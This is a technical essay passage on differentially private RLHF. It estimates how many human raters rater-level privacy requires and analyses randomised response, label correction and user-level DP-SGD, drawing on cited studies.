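A calculation gives a rough estimate of how many raters such a scheme needs. Let z be the noise multiplier for a single release, which is about 3.73 at ε = 1 and 0.60 at ε = 8, with δ = 0.00001 as before. Suppose every rater takes part in all T rounds. With Gaussian noise, the privacy loss grows with √T, so each round needs a multiplier of z√T to keep the total within the guarantee. Each coordinate of the sum then has noise with standard deviation zC√T.

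The gradient has d coordinates, one for each trained parameter. Independent noise in d coordinates has a typical length √d times the noise in one of them, and the server divides the sum by n to get an average. The noise in the average gradient therefore has a length of about

zC√(dT) / n.

The average gradient itself is never longer than C, and it reaches C only if every rater pulls equally hard in the same direction. Dividing by C gives the yardstick:

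noise / clipping limit = z√(dT) / n.

The noise is half as long as the strongest possible signal when there are n = 2z√(dT) raters. The last two columns give the ratio of the noise's length to that signal's length for a pool of forty.

| Trained parameters (d) | Rounds (T) | Raters needed, ε = 1 | Raters needed, ε = 8 | Ratio with 40 raters, ε = 1 | Ratio with 40 raters, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
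| 2,048 | 1 | 340 | 54 | 4.2 | 0.68 |
| 2,048 | 100 | 3,400 | 540 | 42 | 6.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 75,000 | 12,000 | 930 | 150 |

A single round can give a crude but usable linear reward model. If all the weights start at zero, the model gives every answer the same score, and each label adds to the gradient half the difference in features between the rejected and the chosen answer. One step against that gradient moves the weights towards the features that chosen answers have more of, on average.

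Even for that, forty raters fall short. At ε = 1, they reach a ratio of one half only if the model has 28 weights or fewer and trains in one round. At ε = 8, the limit is about 1,100 weights. For OpenAI's actual reward model, with 6 billion parameters and 519 rounds, the formula gives more than 13 million raters at ε = 1 and about 2 million at ε = 8. (Pools this large also call for a smaller δ. With δ = 0.000001, the 75,000 in the table becomes about 84,000.)

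Some of the pools disclosed since 2022 do much better. The next table applies the middle case, 2,048 weights and 100 rounds, to each of them. The calculations are for a hypothetical reward model, since none of these teams added privacy noise.

| Pool | Raters | Ratio at ε = 1 | Ratio at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Lightning* | 5 | 340 | 54 |
| InstructGPT | about 40 | 42 | 6.8 |
| MultiPref | 227 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
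| GlobalLogic's super raters | almost 2,000 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| HelpSteer3 | over 6,400 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

HelpSteer3 has only slightly more samples than InstructGPT had training prompts, but 160 times as many people labelled its data. For rater-level privacy, the number of raters matters far more than the total number of labels.

The yardstick is rough because training can tolerate noise that is spread over many directions. The total length of the noise grows with √d, but its size in any single direction does not. With forty raters, one round and ε = 1, the noise along the true gradient is about 9% of C, whether the model has ten weights or ten million. The rest of the noise moves the weights perpendicular to the gradient, and the damage depends on the data. If answers vary equally in every direction, this perpendicular noise distorts the scores as much as its length suggests, and the yardstick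 is accurate for a linear model. If answers differ mainly along a few directions, most of the noise does not change the scores, and a smaller pool may be enough. Only experiments can show which case applies, and researchers have run them with 1,800 raters who had fifty labels each.

### What disagreement costs

The yardstick is also too optimistic because raters don't always agree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. That rate was normal for this kind of work. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) reported 72% agreement between labellers.

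An agreement rate translates into signal strength as follows. Suppose that a share p of raters prefers the better-liked answer in every pair. Two random raters then agree with probability

a = p² + (1 − p)².

When the reward model still gives all answers equal scores, labels for A and labels for B contribute equal and opposite gradients. The minority cancels an equal number of the majority, and a fraction 2p − 1 of the signal is left. Rearranging the formula gives

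2p − 1 = √(2a − 1).

At 72.6% agreement, p is 84% and two thirds of the signal remains. The noise is unchanged, so the developer needs about 1.5 times as many raters to restore the signal-to-noise ratio.

Agreement varies with the task. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) reports 83.8% agreement, excluding ties, among three raters who compared the same 400 pairs of images. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports about 80% for legal answers, based on a check of 5% of its 1,331 pairs. Lodoen and Orchard's *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites a lower rate, 63%, for Anthropic's annotators. The table applies these rates to the easiest case above, with 2,048 weights, one round and ε = 1.

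| Agreement | Implied split of raters | Signal left | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 to 0 | 100% | 340 |
| 83.8% | 91 to 9 | 82% | 410 |
| 80% | 89 to 11 | 77% | 440 |
| 72.6% | 84 to 16 | 67% | 500 |
| 63% | 75 to 25 | 51% | 660 |

The last column is a minimum because raters disagree more on some pairs than on others. An agreement rate of 72.6% could also mean that raters were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. Only 45% of the signal would then remain, and the developer would need about 750 raters instead of 500.

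The source of disagreement among raters also affects how much noise the developer must add. If it comes from random mistakes, each rater's mistakes partly cancel within their own gradient and shorten it, so the developer can lower C and reduce the noise in proportion. If raters have stable but opposite tastes, their individual gradients stay long and cancel only in the sum, so lowering C doesn't help.

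Some of the disagreement is random, because people contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. That figure rests on 75 comparisons, so it could easily be off by ten points. Participants were consistent 74% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

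Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many such responses reflect no real preference. One person in the PRISM dataset scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, people scored the harmfulness of prompts, including three pairs that differed only in wording. In 29% of cases, the same person's two scores for a pair were more than 15 points apart. These are scores for single items, and a choice between two answers may well be steadier. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that it is when one answer is clearly better. Still, the scores give a developer reason to doubt that every hidden label contains a preference worth protecting.

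### Careless work behind the encryption

An employer might object that it has to see individual labels to catch careless or malicious raters. Current quality checks do rely on individual labels, and a server that sees only a noisy sum could not run them. Wang and colleagues kept the three labels that agreed best on each sample and discarded samples on which even those three differed widely. *HelpSteer* (2023), which describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset with about 200 raters, reports that Scale AI gave every annotation at least two human reviews. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete answers, failed attention checks and other abnormal behaviour. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students did the labelling, and the researchers still removed 15% of the samples because the students disagreed. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which proposes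 learning from ordinary users, tracks each user's history of choices to estimate how reliable they are.

How much a developer would lose is less clear. Stiennon and colleagues found that excluding workers with lower agreement rates did not help. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without a screening test, and they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened team did. But agreement is only a proxy for quality, and because the researchers in both projects worked closely with their labellers, the results may not carry over to thousands of strangers.

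Filtering can also change what the model learns. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from the harm data, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts, because the consistent raters judged prompts more harmful on average. It is an open question whether this produces a better reward model, and a developer who can't see individual labels can't study it.

One answer to the objection is to inspect only test questions. *Reward Lightning* uses pairs with known answers for 5% of the work and discards all data from anyone who fails them. An encrypted scheme could do the same if devices revealed raters' answers to those pairs and kept the rest hidden. To prevent cheating, each device would have to lock in its labels with a cryptographic commitment before the test questions were identified. The privacy guarantee would not cover the revealed answers, so the tests should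 concern facts rather than opinions.

Test questions work best on raters with a lot of labels. If 5% of the questions were tests, an InstructGPT contractor with 830 rankings would have faced about 42. With a pass mark of 32, about one in 2,000 people who guessed would pass, while a careful rater who gets 90% right would fail about once in 400 attempts. A rater with fifty labels would face two or three tests, and someone who guesses passes two of them a quarter of the time. Ten tests with one mistake allowed would bring that down to 1% but would take up a fifth of the rater's work. Rater-level privacy favours many raters with few labels each, so reliable testing would take up a larger share of each rater's work. Tests also miss some bad data: Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks.

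*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on the "much better" labels because the slight preferences were so unstable. A rater's device could drop slight preferences before it computes the gradient without weakening the privacy guarantee, since the rater's total contribution would still have a maximum length of C.

Malicious raters call for a different safeguard, because a dishonest device could skip the clipping and send a gradient a thousand times too long. A range proof, the same kind of zero-knowledge proof that can check a hidden vote, would prevent this. If one of the forty raters reversed every label, the average could then shift by at most 5% of the clipping limit C. The proof checks only the gradient's size, so it would not detect a rater who chose labels by coin flip.

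The remaining option is to rely on trust instead of encryption. In the simplest version, the developer keeps the labels and signs a contract not to analyse them by rater. The developer can still run all the usual checks, but raters have to trust it to keep the contract, and the finished model can still leak what it learned. A stronger version gives the labels to a third party, which checks them, computes and clips the gradients, adds central noise and passes only the noisy sums to the developer. This takes as many raters as the encrypted scheme, but the forty contractors don't have to upload terabytes.

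Labelling companies are the obvious candidates, since they already recruit and supervise the raters. Scale AI managed three of the four groups behind HelpSteer3, and another vendor, Translated, managed the multilingual one. But vendors may not be independent of the developers. Meta invested $14 billion in Scale AI and hired away its co-founder, according to the AFP report quoted in *New Report by AFP* (Casilli, 2025). Scale AI's clients include OpenAI and Microsoft, both competitors of Meta.

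Raters may have more to fear from the vendor than from the developer, because the vendor decides whether they keep their jobs. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, cites media reports from September 2025 that workers at GlobalLogic lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions.

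## Randomising each label before it is sent

In randomised response, each rater's device flips the label with probability q = 1/(1 + e^ε) before sending it. This needs no encryption, and the raters don't have to be online at the same time. The developer receives an ordinary set of preference labels, except that many are wrong and the developer can't tell which.

### Correcting for the flips

A developer who trains on flipped labels as if they were true will underestimate how much better one answer is than another. Suppose the better answer leads by 2 points, so 88% of raters prefer it. At ε = 1, devices flip 27% of the labels, so only 68% of the labels the developer receives favour the better answer. The Bradley-Terry formula turns 68% into a lead of 0.74 points. Even if the raters were unanimous, only 73% of the labels would favour the better answer, so no lead could appear larger than 1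 point.

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan designed a loss that removes this distortion. Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the label that arrived. The loss for that label is

−(1 − q) · log p + q · log(1 − p).

The first term rewards the model for agreeing with the label, and the second removes part of that reward in case the device flipped the label. Averaged over the random flips, the result is exactly 1 − 2q times the loss on the true label. The developer can divide by 1 − 2q to restore the scale.

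A true label y, which is 1 or 0, contributes (σ(θ·x) − y)·x to the gradient. The correction and the division keep this formula but replace y with e^ε/(e^ε − 1) if a 1 arrived and −1/(e^ε − 1) if a 0 arrived. At ε = 1 these values are 1.58 and −0.58, and at ε = 0.1 they are 10.5 and −9.5. They equal the true label on average, but each is very noisy.

The corrected loss has no lower limit, so a model can keep reducing it by predicting every received label, flipped or not, with increasing confidence. Chowdhury and colleagues prevent this by limiting the size of the weights, and also analyse training that uses each label only once. A large network trained repeatedly on the same flipped labels has no such protection.

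The developer can also keep the ordinary loss and apply it to the probability of receiving the label after a possible flip, which is q + (1 − 2q)p. Chowdhury and colleagues' proof that this works requires ε to be larger than the greatest possible difference between two scores. In *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, Weng, He and Zhou (2025) proved that this method achieves a near-optimal rate at every ε, so the special loss is useful but not essential.

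The DPO method of Jiang and colleagues applies the same correction in another form. For each comparison, their training program usually takes a somewhat larger step than normal towards the rater's choice, and otherwise takes a step in the opposite direction. The sizes and probabilities of these steps are exactly those that the corrected loss produces when labels are randomly flipped, but their program receives the true labels and does the randomising itself. They reject randomised response because it biases training, but it does so only without a correction. In a single pass through the data, moving the flip to the raters' devices should leave the accuracy unchanged. The 63.6% they measured on HH-RLHF at ε = 1, against 64% without privacy, is therefore also a fair estimate for corrected randomised response.

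### Local and central error bounds

For a linear reward model, Chowdhury and colleagues proved limits on the distance between the estimated weights θ̂ and the true weights θ*. Without constants and slowly growing logarithms, the limit for local noise is

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ L/(γκ) · (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) · 1/√n,

and the limit for central noise, for ε up to 1, is

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ L/(γκ) · [1/√n + √(d · log(1/δ)) / (εn)].

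| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of preference labels |
| d | Number of features, and so of weights |
| L | Greatest length of an answer's feature vector |
| γ | Smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve over the permitted range of scores |
| κ | Average squared difference between the compared answers, in the direction where they differ least |
| ε, δ | The privacy guarantee, which covers one label |

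A small κ means that the comparisons hardly test some feature, so the labels give little information about its weight. The number of features affects the local limit through κ, which is at most of order L²/d. A small γ means that some answers are so much better than others that raters nearly always agree, which makes it hard to estimate exactly how much better they are. If scores can differ by up to 5 points, 1/γ is about 150. With factors that large, the limits are more useful for comparing local with central noise than for predicting the error of a particular reward model.

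No local method can do much better. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the average squared error in the predicted differences between scores is at least of the order of

d/n + d/((e^ε − 1)²n),

where the first term is ordinary sampling error and the second is the cost of privacy. For central noise, their lower limit on the squared error of the weights has a privacy term of d/((ε + δ)²n²), which shrinks much faster. (The introduction to the version that Chowdhury and colleagues published in 2024 misprints this term, but the theorem itself is correct.)

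Error from local noise shrinks more slowly than error from central noise, for the same reason as in a vote. Local noise in a sum grows as √n, while central noise, here a single random term in the loss for the whole dataset, stays the same size. Dividing by n to get an average leaves a local error proportional to 1/√n and a central error proportional to 1/n. Sampling error also shrinks as 1/√n, so local noise increases the total error by a fixed factor however many raters take part.

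The table shows the difference for a vote on one pair of answers. It gives the standard error in the estimated share of votes for A, in percentage points, when the population is evenly split and ε = 1. The central column uses Gaussian noise with δ = 0.00001.

| Raters | Sampling error | Added by randomised response | Added by central noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.037 |
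| 1,000,000 | 0.050 | 0.096 | 0.0004 |

With a million raters, central noise is negligible, while randomised response still adds nearly twice the sampling error. In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 artificial labels and three to ten features, Chowdhury and colleagues also found that the error was lowest without privacy, higher with central noise and highest with randomised response.

### The price in labels

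How many more labels would make up for the flips? When raters are evenly split, a label has the same variance before and after a random flip. To correct the estimated share, the developer divides by 1 − 2q, which multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − 2q)². The number of labels must therefore rise by the factor

((e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1))²,

which is 4.7 at ε = 1. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, express the same thing as an effective sample size: n flipped labels are worth (1 − 2q)²n true ones.

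Randomising the labels increases the number of raters needed by a larger factor when raters mostly agree, because the true labels then vary little and most of the variation in what the server receives comes from the flips.

| ε | Labels flipped | Labels needed per true label, raters split 50/50 | Labels needed per true label, raters split 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 401 | 1,111 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 16.7 | 44.5 |
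| 1 | 26.9% | 4.7 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Randomising the roughly 161,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF at ε = 1 leaves about as much information as 34,000 unrandomised ones, if raters are almost equally likely to choose either response. The small drop in accuracy that Jiang and colleagues measured suggests that their model had many more labels than it needed, a surplus that a smaller dataset would not have.

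If each rater gives one label, the multipliers in the table also apply to the number of raters the developer must recruit. They don't apply if raters give many labels each, because randomised response fails when one guarantee has to cover, say, fifty labels from the same person. Randomising labels also doesn't help if the text itself is private, a problem that *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) addresses.

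Adding raters doesn't remove the error caused by dishonest raters either. Weng and colleagues considered a dataset in which a share α of the labels is corrupt. If raters lie but their devices still flip labels at random as intended, the resulting error is proportional to α. If raters tamper with their devices and send labels of their choice, the error is larger by a factor of (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), which is 2.2 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 0.1. This is because the correction for random flipping scales up every label, which gives too much influence to labels that were never randomised.

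### Private labels in RLHF

Wu and colleagues used randomised response to train a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer tunes a language model to score well on the reward model, while a penalty called the KL term keeps it close to the original. Their method fits the reward model to the flipped labels, using the loss that allows for the flips. It then lowers the scores of answers unlike those in the data, so that tuning does not favour answers that score highly only by accident.

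They proved that the tuned model's shortfall from the best possible one is of order 1/((e^ε − 1)²n), and that no local method can improve on this rate. Central noise also gives a fast 1/n rate, but here the rate arises because the shortfall depends on the square of the reward model's error, which shrinks as 1/√n. Privacy at ε = 1 still multiplies the number of labels needed by 4.7.

The experiment used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 38,821 training comparisons from HH-RLHF, with another 2,313 held out for testing. The third column below gives the equivalent number of true labels for the training set, calculated with the formula for evenly split raters.

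| Model | ε | Worth in true labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | none | 0 | 53.8% |
| Private RLHF | 0.1 | 97 | 53.0% |
| Private RLHF | 0.5 | 2,300 | 55.4% |
| Private RLHF | 2 | 22,500 | 60.7% |
| DPO without privacy | none | 38,821 | 70.4% |

With a test set of this size, chance could explain differences of up to about 3 points. The models at ε = 0.1 and 0.5 are therefore hard to distinguish from the one before preference training, and only ε = 2 shows a clear gain. Privacy may not explain the 10-point gap between ε = 2 and DPO, because 22,500 labels is still a lot of data. The comparison doesn't include a run of the private method without the flips, which would have separated the effect of privacy from the difference between the two training methods.

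### Letting a model fill in the labels

In *PROPS*, Teku, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to get more information from each randomised label by using a partly trained model. They randomise all the labels, split the data in half and train a first model on one half. This model then predicts the labels in the other half. The method combines each prediction with the randomised label for the same comparison and continues training on the combined labels. It never goes back to the true labels, so the privacy guarantee for each label stays at ε.

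To combine them, the method estimates the model's error rate from how often the predictions and the flipped labels disagree. If they disagree on a share μ of the comparisons, the model's error rate is (μ − q)/(1 − 2q). At ε = 1, for example, disagreement on 46% of comparisons implies an error rate of about 41%.

The method then weights each source by its reliability. The paper's appendix shows that, with only two sources and one vote each, the combined label is always the one from the more reliable source. This is the model's prediction if the model makes fewer errors than the random flipping introduces, and the randomised label otherwise.

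Teku and colleagues tested the method on three small language models. They used 2,000 comparisons from AlpacaEval, 1,000 from HH-RLHF and several hundred from truthy-dpo, a dataset about truthfulness. GPT-4 judged the answers to about 100 test prompts per dataset. The table shows how often, in per cent, PROPS won or tied against ordinary randomised response.

| ε | AlpacaEval, Pythia-1B | AlpacaEval, GPT-2 Large | AlpacaEval, GPT-2 Medium | truthy-dpo, Pythia-1B | truthy-dpo, GPT-2 Large | truthy-dpo, GPT-2 Medium |
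|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.2 | 46.8 | 55.4 | 66.4 | 61.6 | 72.2 |
| 0.5 | 64.8 | 75.6 | 86.2 | 56.0 | 71.2 | 60.8 |
| 1 | 59.4 | 70.8 | 84.4 | 63.4 | 52.4 | 46.4 |
| 2 | 51.0 | 37.6 | 75.4 | 62.2 | 58.0 | 54.8 |

Ties count as wins for PROPS, so it would score above 50% against an equally good method. In a related comparison between two and three stages of PROPS, 9% to 18% of the contests were ties, which would put that score at 55% to 59%. About ten of the 24 results are clearly above that range, several are inside it and the rest are below it. Against DP-SGD, which clips gradients and adds Gaussian noise to them during training, PROPS scored between 51% and 81% for ε up to 1. DP-SGD also protects the prompts and answers, which is harder than protecting the labels alone.

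The reported error rates raise a further doubt about the gains. For one series of first-stage models, Teku and colleagues compared the predictions with the true labels. At ε = 0.1 the model was wrong on 41% of comparisons, which is lower than the 47.5% of labels that randomised response flips. At ε = 0.5 the model was wrong on 40%, while randomised response flips 38%, and at ε = 1 the figures were 37% and 27%. With these error rates, PROPS would use the model's predictions only at ε = 0.1. At the higher values it would train on the same flipped labels as ordinary randomised response. Unless the other models made far fewer errors, something else, perhaps the training schedule, must explain a result like 86% at ε = 0.5.

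At ε = 0.1, where the predictions do help, they probably depend little on the raters' labels. Half of the AlpacaEval set is 1,000 labels, which at this ε carry as much information as two or three true ones. A model that is right 59% of the time must have learned most of that skill before it was trained on these labels. Training on its predictions may well produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly, but it mostly replaces the raters' preferences with the model's own.

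### Survey answers from whole regions

*Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (Qi, Wang and Wang, 2026) applied randomised response to answers from the World Values Survey, which has polled people in more than 120 societies about politics, religion, gender and other values. Respondents choose a point on a scale instead of comparing two answers. For instance, they rate how often journalists cover their country's elections fairly, with four options from "very often" to "not at all often".

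The study used 94 questions. For each one, Qi and colleagues reduced the answers of a group of respondents to a single label, usually the median. A language model rewrote each question 20 times. All versions of a question went into the same set, which gave 1,500 training samples from 75 questions and 380 test samples from the other 19. Two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, learned to predict the group's label from the question.

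They compared three privacy mechanisms:

- **Randomised response** replaces the group's answer. With K options, it keeps the answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1) and otherwise picks one of the others at random.
- **The exponential mechanism** draws the group's answer at random, giving popular options a higher chance. If c_k respondents chose option k, its probability is proportional to e^(ε·c_k/2).
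- **DP-SGD** leaves the labels alone and adds noise to the gradients.

The error measure is the average distance between the predicted and the actual answer, as a fraction of the scale. These are the best results for the larger model, Qwen3.5-9B:

| Mechanism | Lowest error | ε at that point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.092 | none |
| Randomised response | 0.089 | 16 |
| Exponential mechanism | 0.129 | 32 |
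| DP-SGD | 0.145 | 513 |

At ε = 16 on a four-point scale, the chance that randomised response changes even one of the 1,500 labels is about one in 2,000, so it is unsurprising that it does not appear to reduce performance. Its slight lead over training without privacy is probably chance, since Qi and colleagues ran each setting once with a fixed random seed.

A second experiment tested more protective values of ε. It used Global OpinionQA, a dataset of how people in different countries answered multiple-choice questions, and scored how closely a model's answers matched a country's, with 1 as a perfect match. Training without privacy raised the score from 0.686 to 0.843. Randomised response raised it to 0.748 at ε = 1, about 40% of the improvement without privacy, and to 0.836 at ε = 5. The exponential mechanism raised it to 0.729 at ε = 1.

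### Whose answer the noise hides

In the survey study, randomised response comes after the averaging, so respondents have to trust whoever collects their answers. It protects the regional answer, which suits the attack Qi and colleagues had in mind, where someone uses the trained model to work out which region a set of answers came from. It also hides each respondent's part in the regional answer, but adds far more noise than that requires. On a four-point scale at ε = 1, it keeps the regional answer only 48% of the time, however many people answered.

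The exponential mechanism protects one respondent's answer to one question. A respondent who switches options changes two counts by 1, which changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. The noise therefore matters less as the group grows. If forty respondents split 16, 12, 8 and 4 over the four options, the mechanism picks the most popular option 86% of the time at ε = 1. With four hundred respondents and the same proportions, it picks a less popular option about twice in a billion draws.

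The measured results don't fit that calculation well. The exponential mechanism's error kept falling until ε reached about 10, which suggests that the groups were very small or that the experiment added more noise than the formula requires. Its error also stayed high at large ε because, without privacy noise, the mechanism returns the most common answer, and in this study models trained on those labels did worse than models trained on medians or means.

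The rewriting weakens the guarantee for the regional answer. Qi and colleagues count a change to one of the 1,500 labels as the unit of privacy, and they treat each sample separately when calculating how many labels change. But the 20 versions of a question all start with the same regional answer, so randomising each version separately gives that answer a guarantee of 20ε rather than ε. At ε = 1, someone who saw all 20 labels could recover an answer on a four-point scale nearly nine times in ten by taking the most common label. The developer should avoid this by randomising once per question and copying the result to all 20 versions.

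The guarantee for a whole respondent is even weaker. Each person answers all 94 questions, so ε = 1 per answer adds up to ε = 94 per person. The trained model uses only 75 of the questions, so its total is ε = 75. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this weaker guarantee but expect the practical risk to be limited because the records contain no names. Removing names makes it harder to link answers to people, but it does not lower ε.

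Keeping the total at ε = 1 would leave each question an ε of about 0.011. Randomised response would then keep a four-point answer 25.2% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. With forty respondents, the exponential mechanism would pick the most popular answer 26% of the time. Its accuracy depends on ε multiplied by the counts, so it would need 94 times as many respondents, about 3,800, to get back to 86%. The tighter composition rule that Teku and colleagues use allows an ε of about 0.021 per question if δ is 0.00001, so about 1,900 respondents would be enough.

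Adding noise to the averages instead would need fewer people. Qi and colleagues calculate that one person's answer can move a mean by at most the width of the scale divided by the number of respondents, but can sometimes move a median across the whole scale. They do not use this calculation to set the noise. If 1,000 people answered 94 four-point questions, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.11 points to each mean would protect all of a person's answers together at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. A mean is a sum divided by a known number, so secure aggregation could compute it without anyone seeing an individual's answers.

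## Training on 1,800 raters with fifty labels each

In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with a privacy guarantee that covers everything a rater contributed. One experiment used 1,800 raters with fifty labels each, which is far more raters than InstructGPT used but within reach of a large labelling company. Their method, AUP-RLHF, treats the prompts and answers as public and adds noise to gradients instead of flipping labels. At ε = 8 per rater, it improved a summarization model, but at ε = 3 the resulting model usually lost to the version from before preference training.

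### Flipping fifty labels

Randomised response can protect a whole rater if the rater's labels share one ε. With fifty labels and ε = 8, each label gets 0.16, so the device sends the true label 54% of the time and the opposite label 46% of the time. If raters are about evenly split, the flipped labels from n raters with m labels each are worth

nm · ((e^(ε/m) − 1) / (e^(ε/m) + 1))²

true ones. Here that reduces 90,000 labels to about 570. At ε = 3 they are worth about 80, and at ε = 1 only nine.

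Extra labels from the same rater eventually do harm, because all of that rater's labels must share ε. Zhang and colleagues prove an error bound for this method that grows with √m when m is large. A developer who wants to flip labels should therefore ignore most of each rater's fifty. The table shows how many true labels the data is calculated to be worth when each of the 1,800 devices sends only some of its fifty labels.

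| Labels sent per rater | Worth at ε = 3 | Worth at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 920 | 4,200 |
| 10 | 400 | 2,600 |
| 50 | 80 | 570 |

The best choice is one label per rater at ε = 3 and four at ε = 8. Zhang and colleagues used randomised response as a baseline but divided ε among all of a rater's labels, so their comparison understates how well the method can perform. Finer accounting with δ = 0.00001 would also help, but using all fifty labels per rater would still yield only about 230 true labels at ε = 3 and 1,300 at ε = 8.

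### Group privacy and user-wise DP-SGD

Adding noise to gradients avoids this problem. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares two simple ways to do this, which Zhang and colleagues later used as baselines.

**Group privacy** extends ordinary DP-SGD, which protects single records. The developer keeps at most k records per person and adds enough noise to hide all k together. **User-wise DP-SGD** clips each person's average gradient, as in the scheme for the forty contractors, but without encryption and with a random batch of people in each round.

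Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 240,173 emails from the energy company Enron, with each sender as a privacy unit, and on 9,600 book summaries, with each book as a unit. The averages of 13.2 emails per sender and 52.2 summaries per book imply about 18,000 senders and 184 books. The results are in perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| ε | Emails, group privacy | Emails, user-wise | Books, group privacy | Books, user-wise |
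|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 | 27.50 | 27.43 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 | 27.41 | 27.29 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 | 27.17 | 27.15 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 | 27.00 | 27.02 |

User-wise DP-SGD did better in seven of the eight comparisons, but by at most 0.2. The methods differ more in how they handle extra records. Under group privacy, a larger k brings in more data but also more noise, and at ε = 1 five emails per sender worked better than ten. User-wise DP-SGD needs no more noise for more records, and on the books at ε = 1 its perplexity fell from 27.62 with two records per book to 27.35 with twenty. That makes it the more natural choice for raters with fifty labels each.

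Adding noise for privacy made results much worse on both datasets. Without noise, user-wise DP-SGD reached about 18.6 on the emails and 24.1 on the books. Raising ε from 0.5 to 8 closed 41% of the gap to the noiseless result on the emails but only 12% on the books. The books had a user pool a hundred times smaller, which would explain the difference, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

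### Less noise when raters agree

User-wise DP-SGD adds noise in proportion to the clipping limit C. But if all the raters' gradients lie close together, replacing one rater moves the average much less than C allows for. In *User-level Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Asi and Liu (2023) found a way to add less noise in this case while still protecting raters who disagree. Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to preference labels.

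In each round, the server does the following:

1. It picks a random batch of raters, 50 in the experiments, and averages each rater's gradients.
2. For each rater, it counts how many gradients in the batch lie within a distance τ (tau) of that rater's own, which is included in the count. It adds noise to the average count and stops training if the result is below a slightly randomised threshold of about 40, four fifths of the batch.
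3. It counts again with a distance of 2τ. It drops raters with fewer than 25 gradients in range, keeps those with at least 34 and decides at random for the rest. A rater with 30 in range stays with probability 60%.
4. It averages the gradients that are left, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to τ and updates the reward model.

The random decisions in step 3 prevent one rater's presence from changing whether many others are included at once. Step 2 needs noise because the decision to stop also depends on private labels.

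This method can use a rater's extra labels to reduce the noise. If every rater's labels come from the same distribution, the typical distance between two raters' averages shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The developer can then shrink τ at the same rate, and the noise shrinks in proportion to τ.

### Upper and lower error bounds

Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound for a linear reward model with d weights. If the comparisons test all features about equally, the error in the weights is at most of the order of

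d/√(nm) + d√d/(εn√m).

They also prove that no rater-level method can guarantee an error below the order of

d/√(nm) + √d/(εn√m).

Both formulas omit logarithms. The first term, the sampling error, is the same in both. The privacy term in the upper bound is d times the one in the lower bound, a gap Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Their introduction gives only the privacy term of the upper bound, which makes the improvement over randomised response look larger than it is once sampling error dominates.

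Lowy, Liu and Asi (2024) point out in *Faster Algorithms for User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* that, for group privacy, the privacy term does not fall as m grows. The next table compares how more raters and more labels affect the three approaches.

| Method | Privacy error is proportional to | Twice as many raters | Twice as many labels per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping all labels | √m / √n | 29% less | 41% more |
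| Group privacy | 1 / n | 50% less | no change |
| Outlier removal | 1 / (n√m) | 50% less | 29% less |

Even with outlier removal, adding raters reduces the privacy error more than collecting extra labels from existing raters. A developer can halve the error by doubling the number of raters or by asking each existing rater for four times as many labels.

One of the paper's formulas is upside down. Zhang and colleagues give the noise multiplier as proportional to

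nε / (b√(T · ln(1/δ))),

where b is the number of raters in a batch and T the number of rounds. That would mean more noise for a weaker guarantee and less noise for a longer training run. The proof by Asi and Liu, on which the result relies, implies the reciprocal. The mistake probably did not affect the experiments, because Zhang and colleagues recommend accounting software for calculating the noise in practice, and the noise they report falls as ε rises.

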